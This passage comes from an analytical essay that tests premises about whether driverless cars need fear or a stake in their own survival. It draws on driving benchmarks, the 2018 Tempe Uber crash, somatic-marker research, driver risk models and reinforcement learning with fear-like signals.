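| Average of the ensemble | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst network in the ensemble | 87% | 88% | 42% |

These results only partly support premise 2. Even the best planner failed most of the roundabout trials, but it handled most of the hills and odd turns, which were just as new to it. The ensemble's disagreement four seconds before a crash was a useful warning sign, but the single network's own score was not. When the researchers let the planner request a demonstration each time disagreement passed a threshold, its success rate on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. They concede, however, that a system updated this way can lose what it learned earlier.

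The demonstrations came from the simulator's autopilot, a program that follows written rules. The autopilot handled roundabouts without a life to lose or a living body, so the lack of these doesn't explain the networks' difficulty there. But the autopilot had direct access to the state of the simulated world, which no real car has, so its success doesn't show that written rules are enough on a real street.

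### Rare events from real traffic

CARNOVEL dates from 2020, and newer tests use recordings of unusual events on real roads. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Waymo released. In a check of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software flagged 0.1% as unusual, and human reviewers kept about a third of that. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, showing events such as a scooter falling and a flock of birds on the road.

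A model receives the camera images up to a critical moment and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, where 6 is the minimum for a safe and feasible path. The model's path gets the score of a rated path if it stays close to it, and a lower score, but never below 4, if it strays.

Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning before it predicts a path, has the highest score Xu and colleagues list from the 2025 challenge, at 7.986. Reasoning doesn't fully explain its lead, since another reasoning model scored only 7.556, about the same as a small network without language at 7.543. Poutine's designers also used the benchmark's own score as a reward in training.

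A score of 7.986 is hard to interpret because a model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the segments and 4 in the rest would average 8, and so would a model that drove acceptably in all of them. No car follows the predicted path either, so a small early error has no chance to grow into a large one. The events are also rare, but most of them were foreseen. Waymo's researchers defined categories such as debris and cyclists losing control before they searched for examples, and they released 2,037 of the segments for training. A good score is therefore evidence about how a model handles ambiguity, but only weak evidence about how it handles unawareness.

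### Models that reason in words

A driver who takes a diesel spill for ice and stays off the brake is using general knowledge. Language models contain a great deal of general knowledge, and engineers hope it will help a car in situations its driving data don't cover. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, built by the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes images from two forward cameras and data on the car's recent motion. It then writes a short explanation that links what is on the road to a decision, for instance that the car should stop because of a stop sign and an SUV already in the intersection. Another network turns the images and the explanation into a path for the next six seconds. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second.

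In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, this model left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that produced only a path. It came too close to another road user in 3% of cases, compared with 4% for the path-only version, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error.

NVIDIA's researchers also checked whether the model's explanations matched its path. After training on labelled examples, the model scored 0.62 out of 1 for consistency. When they then rewarded it for explanations that a larger model graded highly, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. A separate reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85. The rate of close encounters fell most, from 6.2% to 3.7%, when they added a reward for safe paths, which doesn't depend on the wording of the explanations.

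A model's explanation could match its planned path perfectly without determining it, since both could follow independently from the images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports evidence that this often happens. Removing the written reasoning from a set of driving models barely changed their planning scores, while removing data on the car's motion and route lowered them a great deal.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models identify what matters in a scene. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle on the right. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on such differences. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly,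 where guessing would give about 46%, and four of the 13 did worse than chance. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to plan better paths. When a question changed the scene, for example by turning the light red, most models either overreacted or planned almost the same path as before.

A lack of correlation across so few models can't show that the words have no effect in any one of them. A more direct test is to change the words, or remove the object they mention, and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes such a method. Other researchers are trying to strengthen the link between the words and the path during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a reward for reasoning that is faithful to the action.

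The weak link between a system's explanation and its driving doesn't clearly set it apart from people, since a driver who brakes out of habit and explains it a moment later also gives an explanation that didn't govern the braking. The weak link still matters for premise 2, because general knowledge that appears only in the explanation can't improve how the car drives.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driving system's record of the last few seconds:

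| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
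| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. It predicted her path from the usual goal of the type of object it had classified her as. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even then it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it did so only for pedestrians near a crosswalk. If the classification had remained stable, however, it could have predicted the crossing from her movement.

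The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. After that second, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 23 mph if it had started to brake as soon as it detected the emergency, with the same maximum force but the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

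The crash is a poor example of premise 2. The unstable classifications may well have been a learned system's failure with an unfamiliar combination of person and bicycle, but the loss of her earlier positions, the missing goal and the delay all came from rules that engineers had written. The software's design also left out a hazard that the people involved knew about. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course prepared them for it.

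The human operator also failed to prevent the crash. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She had a clear line of sight to the woman throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Because the operator was inattentive, the crash provides little evidence about human judgement in unfamiliar situations, but it is evidence against relying on a person as the fallback when that person has nothing to do for most of the drive.

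Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Still, the simulations suggest that ordinary engineering would have prevented this death.

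### Mistakes across a whole fleet

More recent failures involve cars that carry the public. The magazine article *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. It issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update. Waymo also recalled 3,871 cars in 2026 after some had entered closed freeway construction zones. None of the 13 incidents involved a crash or injury.

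Every American driver's handbook covers stopped school buses, so these incidents can't show how the cars deal with a situation nobody has anticipated. Defant doesn't say whether the fault was in a learned component. He points out that human drivers illegally pass school buses by the thousands, but without rates for both groups, this doesn't show whether human drivers or the cars do it more often.

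He also sees an advantage in software, because one correction can change the behaviour of thousands of cars at once. But cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake when they meet a confusing new road layout, for much the same reason that the models in an ensemble can all be wrong together. Every car in the fleet can repeat the mistake until somebody notices and corrects it. Human drivers would misread the layout in various ways, and many would get it right.

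### Missing coverage or a difference in kind

Human drivers also fail in unfamiliar situations, much as learned systems do under distribution shift. A British driver in France may look the wrong way at a junction, because years of practice have taught them to expect traffic from the other direction. Drivers sometimes pull out in front of a motorcycle after looking straight at it, apparently because they were checking for cars. The usual rule of thumb for response times implies that people take about twice as long to respond to a surprise as to something they expect.

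Premise 2 supports a difference in kind only if better training and design could not remove the machines' failures. So far, both have reduced many of them. Demonstrations helped Filos and colleagues' planner and greatly reduced collisions in Ma and colleagues' simulations of hidden road users. But more data bring diminishing returns. When NVIDIA's researchers increased a small model's training data from 100,000 video segments to 500,000, its error in predicting the car's path fell from 1.02 metres to 0.88. With 2 million segments it fell only to 0.87, though the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, which may have limited the gain.

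The data will also always leave something out. If a kind of event happens on average once in 10 million kilometres, a fleet that has driven 100 million kilometres has almost certainly recorded it. If it happens once in a billion kilometres, there is a 90% chance that the fleet has never met it. With more driving, the events still unrecorded will be rarer, but there will always be some, so a car also needs a reasonable response to situations it can't interpret.

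That response is harder to design than it sounds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, notes that detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if the rest of the system acts on it. The survey also warns that no response is safe everywhere, and that stopping at once can be dangerous. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, for example, and in 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise made a crash worse by pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Slowing early remains the best general precaution, but a car can do so only if something in the scene, or its engineers' choice of speed, prompts it to.

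Those who argue for a difference in kind can still point to how little practice people need. Somebody who drives 13,000 km a year for fifty years covers 650,000 km, and has a 94% chance of never meeting an event that happens once in 10 million km. Human drivers can't be relying on previous experience of such events, yet many of them cope when one occurs. This is good evidence that people and learned systems work by different mechanisms. People most likely cope by using knowledge from the rest of their lives, such as how water flows or what a frightened dog will do.

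It is still unclear whether a machine could use such knowledge equally well. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on, and found that training for driving had lowered scores on the study's causal questions by between 2 and 34 percentage points. They attribute the size of the loss to the choice of rewards in training, which engineers can change. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2, that learned systems often fail in unfamiliar situations and may give no warning when they do, but it doesn't show that such failures are inevitable.

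## How fear and danger to oneself affect a human driver's decisions

According to premise 3, danger to the driver's own life guides human judgement. A useful guide has to influence what people do and improve it, but fear of a crash could change how people drive without making them drive any better.

Since drivers hardly deliberate in an emergency, danger most likely guides them through feelings, if it guides them at all.

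### Gut feelings and a card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the best-known theory of how feelings steer choices. He based it on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions in everyday life. In *Descartes' Error* (Damasio, 1994), he argues that people facing many options need a criterion to rank them, and that somatic markers provide it. A somatic marker is a bodily feeling that a person has learned to associate with a kind of outcome, and it steers a choice before or without deliberation. For example, a driver who once slid on wet leaves may feel uneasy on seeing leaves on a bend, and slow down before thinking about it.

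In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues describe the test they devised to study such patients. The player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know which decks lose money in the long run, or that the game ends after 100 cards. The table gives the pay-offs for the first ten cards of each deck, taken from *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

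| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and so gives a rough measure of arousal. They also stopped the game from time to time to ask what the players knew. After about ten cards, healthy players began to sweat before taking a card from a bad deck and to prefer the good decks. On average they had no hunch about the decks until about the 50th card, and could not explain the game until about the 80th. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated after a win or a loss, but not in the seconds before a choice. They kept going back to the bad decks, and several did so even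 after working out which decks were bad.

If this is right, knowing about a danger does not make somebody avoid it unless they also feel something. That would strongly support premise 3, but psychologists have disputed almost every step of the argument.

### Knowledge or feeling

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players knew more than the 1997 questions had revealed. They ran the game with 20 people using the original questions and 20 others using more detailed ones, such as what average result the player expected from each deck. Answers to the detailed questions showed that most players had considerable knowledge early in the game, so they may have chosen well because they knew which decks were better. However, Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so they could not rule out an even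 earlier bodily response.

In their reply, Bechara and colleagues say that their hypothesis requires an emotional signal, whether or not the player also has conscious knowledge. They rely mainly on the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. Maia and McClelland had explained these patients differently. The bad decks pay well at first, so avoiding them means reversing a preference, which people with this kind of brain damage sometimes find difficult. Bechara and colleagues answer that the patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They add that reversing a preference itself requires an emotional signal to stop. This second answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure to stop would then count as a missing emotional signal.

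Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) noted in a critical review that the evidence for the hypothesis came largely from this one game. Bechara and colleagues had already rejected that claim, because Damasio based the hypothesis on patients he had studied before the game existed. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, which summarises the criticisms by Dunn and others, mentions two further problems. It is unclear whether the players' emotions come before their choices or follow from them, and other explanations fit the same data.

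Later results suggest that the effect is real but small. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and playing well, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in how well people played. Few of the studies it reviewed reported following standard procedures.

Healthy players also do worse at the game than the original account implies. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that the players who answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B but only 14 from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount. These players chose deck B about as often as the good decks. Chiu and colleagues conclude that how often a deck wins or loses influences people more than its long-run result. The finding is tentative because each group had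 only 20 players, but it matters for driving, where dangerous habits also go unpunished nearly every time.

Researchers also disagree about whether the body is involved. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that the evidence is overwhelmingly against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions. The hypothesis does allow for a shortcut, described in *Unconscious knowledge*, in which the brain reproduces the effect of a bodily state without producing the state. Premise 3 can be true either way, because fear could guide a driver without a bodily response.

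The more serious problem for premise 3 is that nobody in the card game is in danger, because the players can lose only play money. Even if Damasio is right about them, the experiment shows that feelings about losses help people choose when their lives are not at risk.

### The driver on the ice

Damasio himself describes a case that counts against the idea that fear improves driving. One of his patients with ventromedial damage drove to the laboratory on a winter day after freezing rain. He said the drive had been no different from usual, except that he had needed to follow the proper procedures for ice. He had seen a woman ahead of him skid on a patch of ice. According to the patient, she panicked and braked instead of pulling gently out of the skid, and her car went into a ditch. He then drove over the same patch without trouble. Damasio calls the lack of normal somatic markers "enormously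 advantageous" here, because most people would have had to make a deliberate effort not to brake.

The next day, Damasio offered the patient two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. The patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

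The story about the ice is one man's recollection, and the woman's panic is his interpretation. If his account is accurate, a person handled danger well with little or no fear, so fear is not necessary for good human driving, at least on ice.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that the patient was not exercising judgement on the ice, because he knew a rule that settled what he should do. No rule settled the choice of date, and he could not make it. This reply is fair, but it weakens the premise, because neither date threatened his life. He seems to have lacked a sense that the question did not deserve more time, which has little to do with fear of death. A driving system also needs something to end its search for the best path, but its engineers can set a time limit.

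The defender's better reply is that the patient's calm may have been less useful before he reached the ice. Damasio had been worried about the roads that day, and somebody with normal fear might have postponed the visit or driven more slowly all the way. Damasio makes a similar point about an airline pilot landing in bad weather. The pilot must not let feelings disturb attention to the details of the landing, but needs feelings to hold on to larger goals, such as protecting the lives of everyone on board. On this view, fear helps a driver decide whether to set out and how fast to go, but does harm once the car is sliding.

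### Whether drivers keep their fear constant

If fear helps drivers choose a speed, there should be signs of it in ordinary driving. Taylor looked for them in the early 1960s by measuring drivers' skin conductance on the road. In that study, described in *What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018), 12 people each drove 100 km on roads near London. Their average skin response was about the same in a busy shopping area, where they drove slowly and accidents per kilometre were frequent, as on a country road, where they drove fast and accidents were rare. Across 40 stretches of road, the correlation between skin response and speed was −0.04. Taylor concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep the apparent risk of an accident roughly constant. Apparent risk is how dangerous the situation seems to the driver, who need not know any probabilities.

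Suppose a shopping street has four accidents per million kilometres and a country road has one. A driver who travels at 20 km/h on the street and 80 km/h on the country road faces the same danger per hour on both, 80 accidents per million hours of driving.

Taylor admitted that skin conductance would also stay constant if it had nothing to do with the risk of driving.

Gerald Wilde nevertheless used Taylor's findings as a main support for his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis. Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps its internal states within the range it needs to keep working, as when the body holds its temperature steady. In Wilde's theory, each driver has a target level of risk and drives faster or slower to return to it. The theory predicts that if engineers make a road safer, drivers will speed up until they are in as much danger as before.

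Drivers do adapt in this direction. Melman and colleagues cite a study in which people drove faster on lit roads than on unlit ones. But they say the extra speed cancels only part of the safety benefit of lighting, whereas Wilde's theory implies that it should cancel all of it unless drivers' target level of risk changes. Leonard Evans, who studied traffic safety at General Motors, argued in the 1980s that accident data contradict the theory. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, object that the theory is too vague about its mechanism to test properly. They also point out that a driver who held risk at a fixed level would always be making corrections, for example to stay exactly in the middle of the lane, whereas real drivers let the car wander and correct it only when it gets too close to the edge.

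Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed a theory that fits this behaviour better. In their theory, drivers feel no need to act until the risk they perceive exceeds a threshold, and then they correct their speed or position. Fear would therefore prompt a driver to act only occasionally, and a driver who keeps good safety margins may hardly ever feel it.

Ray Fuller suggested that drivers control how difficult driving is, slowing down when it becomes too demanding and speeding up when it becomes too easy. In one of his experiments, 40 people watched videos of roads at various speeds and rated how hard it would be to drive there. Their ratings rose steadily with speed. If Fuller is right, a driver who isn't afraid could still slow down on a narrow road because steering takes more effort.

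Melman and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulator with 24 people, on lanes from 2.0 to 3.6 metres wide. When participants could choose their speed, they drove faster on wider lanes. When they had to drive at 130 km/h, they were outside the lane 26% of the time on the narrowest lane and 0.03% of the time on the widest, but their skin conductance was almost the same on both. Skin conductance stayed constant, as Taylor's theory predicts, but apparently only because the task did not affect it at all. The results did not fit Fuller's theory well either, because participants who chose their own speed still found wide lanes easier. The number of small steering corrections best matched the speeds drivers chose.

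Participants in a simulator face no physical danger, and Melman and colleagues accept that this may have reduced the variation in tension. The experiment therefore can't show that fear has no effect on a real road. But the participants slowed down on narrow lanes even though all they could lose was a good score for avoiding cones, so drivers can behave as if they were avoiding physical danger when there is none.

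### A formula for perceived risk

Kolekar and colleagues turned Näätänen and Summala's theory into a program. It divides the scene into a grid and gives each object a cost according to the danger it poses. It also calculates a field *z* around the car's predicted path, which stands for the driver's belief about where the car may be in the next few seconds. The perceived risk *C* is the product of the two, added up over all points of the grid:

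C = Σ cost(x,y) × z(x,y)

z = a × exp(−d²/2σ²)

a = p(s − vt)²  and  σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c

Here *s* is the distance ahead along the path, *d* the distance to the side of it, *v* the speed, *t* how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and δ the steering angle. The other letters are constants, and *k* may differ between the inside and the outside of a bend. The field falls with distance and reaches zero at *vt*, the farthest point the driver considers. It widens when the driver turns the wheel, because people steer less accurately in sharp turns.

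Suppose *t* is 3 seconds and a parked car blocks the lane 20 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the driver looks 41.7 metres ahead, and the field's height at the parked car is (20 − 41.7)² = 469 times *p*. At 30 km/h the driver looks 25 metres ahead, and the height is 25 times *p*. Slowing to 30 km/h therefore reduces this part of the perceived risk by about 95%. The program drives at its preferred speed as long as *C* is below a threshold. Otherwise, it slows or steers.

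Kolekar and colleagues compared the program with published studies of drivers in seven situations: bends, lanes of different widths, parked cars that jut into the road, hazards beside the road, following another car, overtaking and meeting oncoming traffic. Like human drivers, the program cut corners, slowed more for tight bends, and drove faster and wandered more in wide lanes. It also moved away from parked cars, kept a nearly constant time gap behind the car in front, and braked harder when it approached that car faster. The researchers had not programmed a separate rule for any of these situations.

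The comparison covers only the direction of each effect, and the researchers took the program's constants from one 25-year-old man in a simulator. The program made some mistakes that no sensible driver would. After overtaking, it did not move fully back into its own lane, because its risk estimate on a wide empty road was already below the threshold. It would speed up at an intersection, because there is more open road there and it does not account for traffic that might come from the side. Engström and colleagues, who built the model driver that slows down to look behind a parked vehicle, criticise the program for covering only static scenes without other road users. That is slightly unfair, because Kolekar and colleagues did simulate moving cars, but those cars kept to constant speeds and the program ignored any uncertainty about what they would do next. It would slow beside the van because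 the van takes up room, not because a child might be behind it. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* partly removes this weakness by giving each of two merging drivers a risk threshold and a belief about the other's plans.

There is therefore good evidence that the danger drivers perceive influences how they drive. They slow down and keep their distance where a crash seems likely or would be serious. There is much less evidence that they do so because they feel fear, and hardly any that separates danger to themselves from danger to others. The closest is a study that Kolekar and colleagues used for comparison, in which drivers kept away from water on one side of the road and towards grass on the other. But the study used a simulator, so the drivers were in no physical danger. The program produces the same caution without fear, as does the model driver that slows beside a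 parked vehicle.

### Panic

Other drivers, like the woman on the ice, make a dangerous situation worse. Some press the accelerator in an emergency when they mean to brake. In the 1980s, many American drivers reported that their cars had suddenly accelerated by themselves. A government investigation published in 1989 found that, where the car had no fault, the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The psychologist Richard Schmidt argued in the same year that the foot misses the brake because human movements ordinarily vary. The car then surges forward, and the startled driver pushes harder on what seems to be the brake. If he was right, fear prevents the driver from correcting the slip rather than causing it.

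A 1994 review by Adams for the University of Michigan found that drivers also tend to brake without steering, even when steering would avoid the crash. Fear may narrow their attention to the obstacle, but habit explains the braking equally well, since drivers brake hard far more often than they swerve. Braking is often the better choice, because it makes any crash less severe, while a swerve may take the car into other traffic.

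Some people freeze in an emergency. John Leach, a psychologist who studied survival in disasters, argued in 2004 that this happens when they have no suitable response ready and working one out takes longer than the emergency lasts. His evidence came mainly from disasters such as fires and sinking ships, and it is difficult to apply to driving because a driver who does nothing before a crash may have frozen or may never have seen the hazard.

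These cases show that fear is an unreliable guide at the moment of danger. They don't show that it does more harm than good in an emergency, because investigators hear about drivers who panicked and crashed but not about those whose fright made them react a little sooner and avoid a crash. Leach's explanation also suggests that a response the driver has already practised works better, and the patient on the ice had one.

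### Where fear of dying gives no protection

Even fear that worked perfectly would protect only the driver and anyone else in the car. Suppose a driver can either brake in a straight line, with a 50% chance of killing a child pedestrian, or steer into a wall, with a 5% chance of dying and no danger to the child. A driver guided only by self-preservation would brake, even if the child were certain to die. A driver who chooses the wall does so out of care for the child, which is premise 5.

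Fear of dying doesn't reliably protect drivers. In the United States, about three in ten road deaths occur in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Alcohol makes people worse at driving and less afraid of driving badly, so they feel less fear when they are more likely to crash. Tiredness also makes it harder for drivers to notice danger, including that they are too tired to drive safely.

Using a phone at the wheel resembles choosing deck B, which pays nine times out of ten and then costs more than it has paid, but on the road the penalty is far rarer. Suppose a glance at a phone causes a crash once in 100,000 times. A driver who takes ten such glances a day would crash about once every 27 years, and until then every glance would bring a small reward. Such a driver has almost no chance to learn from experience to fear the phone. People can also learn to fear things that have never happened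 to them, but these fears don't always match the danger. Damasio notes that most people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving between the same two cities is far more dangerous. He defends this fear as "survival-oriented" because people are less likely to survive a plane crash than a car crash. But a traveller's chance of dying on the journey also depends on how likely a crash is, and planes rarely crash. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 2001 because people drove instead of flying.

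Danger to oneself improves driving only in some situations. It probably helps most in the minutes before an emergency, when it gives drivers a reason to slow down in fog or leave more room behind a lorry. It helps much less during the emergency, when practice matters more and panic can make things worse, and it gives drivers little reason to be careful around pedestrians. Some engineers have nevertheless tried to give machines something like fear by training simulated driving agents on signals derived from the human pulse.

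## Machines trained with fear signals or a stake in their own functioning

According to premise 6, machines have none of the guides that people rely on, nor any equivalent that serves the same function. Engineers have tried to build equivalents of fear and personal danger, so there is some evidence on the second part of the premise.

Most of these systems have a signal that imitates fear, a number that rises when a crash looks likely and that engineers train the system to keep low. A few experimental systems have a stake instead, which means their own errors damage them. For example, a simulated car that drives too close to a hedge receives a signal if it loses ten points, but has a stake if the branches scratch its camera and make its images worse from then on.

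A crash can damage a real driverless car, but copies of the software that chose its path normally keep running in the rest of the fleet, and the damage does not make them drive any worse. Even a system that is damaged by its own errors might not mind the damage as a human driver would. The experiments can show only whether a fear signal or a stake improves a system's performance.

### A reward learned from the human pulse

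When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in their fingers. This reaction often begins before anything has gone wrong. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used it to train a simulated car.

The two Microsoft researchers asked four licensed drivers to find the way out of a maze of walls and ramps in a driving simulator. Each drove for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the driver's pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from images of the driver's view. The network predicted low values close to walls and in tight turns. Its typical error on new images was between 0.10 and 0.19, and the error of random guesses was 0.21 higher on average. Beating random guesses is a weak standard, since a network that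 always predicted the average pulse would do so too.

Next, a simulated car learned to steer through the maze by trial and error. Its reward combined the task with the predicted pulse:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here *r* is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the car can either drive fast beside a wall, with *r* = 0.9 and r̃ = 0.2, or more slowly in the open, with *r* = 0.5 and r̃ = 0.8. The combined rewards are 0.375 and 0.725, so the car earns more in the open. If λ is 1, only speed counts, and the car earns more beside the wall as long as it doesn't crash. A collision ended the attempt and carried a 10-point penalty.

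The predicted pulse helps because a collision penalty comes only after the crash, when the learning program has to identify which of many earlier actions was the mistake. The predicted pulse falls as the wall gets closer, so it provides a warning at every step.

McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, the car learned faster with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with either alone, averaged over ten training runs. Values of λ around 0.25 worked best. With little or no weight on the task, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

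The evidence on collisions is less direct, because the researchers measured how long the car drove before it hit something. Cars that gave more weight to the pulse lasted longer early in training. But this measure favours cars that hardly move, since they also take a long time to hit anything. On the distance task, attempts did not last longer with practice, because the car drove farther but also faster.

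The researchers also trained a car whose only reward at first was the pulse. They reduced the pulse's weight with each attempt, to a half on the second and a hundredth on the hundredth. This car lasted longer before colliding than the car with λ fixed at 0.25, which fits the suggestion that fear works by forming habits that remain after the fear has gone.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network was merely measuring the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced the predicted pulse with a simple formula based on that distance, and the car learned less well. They believe the network had also picked up other dangers, such as turning at high speed. However, they tested only one formula, and engineers might well find a better one.

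The drivers in this experiment used a simulator and were in no danger. The training runs used the pulse model of only one driver, the one whose pulse the network predicted least accurately, though the researchers say the other drivers' models gave similar results. An imprecise model of mild tension was therefore enough to make a simulated car more cautious.

A defender of premise 6 can reply that the car's caution came from a living body. HealthDay's *Passengers Brain Signals May Help Self Driving Cars Make Safer Choices* describes an even more direct case, in which a car drives more cautiously when its passengers' brain activity shows stress. This reply doesn't work for systems that compute their fear signal without measuring anyone's body.

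### Fear computed from predictions

In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) modelled their driving agent on the amygdala, a part of the brain that triggers defensive reactions to threats. The agent's fear signal combines anticipated harm with uncertainty, according to NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the team worked. The researchers report that the agent performed about as well as 30 licensed drivers in dangerous scenarios, and NTU adds that it was better than human drivers at avoiding a vehicle that suddenly cut in. The humans were presumably also in a simulator, so the comparison can't show how the agent would do against drivers who feared for their lives.

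Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, explain in detail how such a signal works. Their method, SAGE, uses an ensemble of networks as a world model. Given the current situation and a possible action, each network predicts what will happen next and how likely a safety violation is. The fear signal is

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

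where ĉ is the predicted probability of a violation, such as a collision, σ̂ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The program also runs the prediction several steps ahead, so that *F* can rise before the danger is close. Suppose β is 0.7. If ĉ is 0.1 and σ̂ is 0.6 as the car approaches a parked van, *F* is 0.25. On an empty road, with ĉ at 0.01 and σ̂ at 0.1, it is about 0.04.

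SAGE is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping average fear at or below a bound F₀. At each step, the training method subtracts μ(F − F₀) from the reward. The weight μ, which sets how strongly fear reduces the reward, rises when average fear is above the bound and falls when it is below.

A bound on the average still allows moments of great danger. If F₀ is 0.10, *F* can be 0.05 for 95% of the time and 1 for the rest, because the average is then 0.0975. During training, SAGE handles such moments by giving control to an expert whenever *F* passes a threshold. The threshold falls as the gap between what the world model predicted and what then happened grows. The researchers call this gap curiosity, and it makes the expert take over sooner in unfamiliar surroundings. SAGE then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better than what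 it would have done.

The researchers also make the crash penalty too large for any reward to offset. Suppose the car can earn at most 1 point per step and never less than 0, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, and a crash comes within ten steps of becoming unavoidable. Those ten steps are then worth at most 9.56 points. A penalty of 10.57 points after ten steps is also worth 9.56 now, so any larger penalty makes every path to a crash worse than every safe path. (This calculation leaves out a further term for fear.) The penalty resembles death in that nothing the car gains beforehand makes up for it, but it is only a number in a calculation, and the simulated car starts again after the crash.

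### How well the fear signals work

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained agents on 400 short traffic scenarios based on Waymo's recordings and tested them on 100 others. They also made more dangerous versions of the scenarios, for instance with cars cutting in sharply. The table shows how often the agents collided in the test scenarios.

| | Recorded traffic | More dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
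| Ordinary learning agent | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| He and colleagues' agent | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

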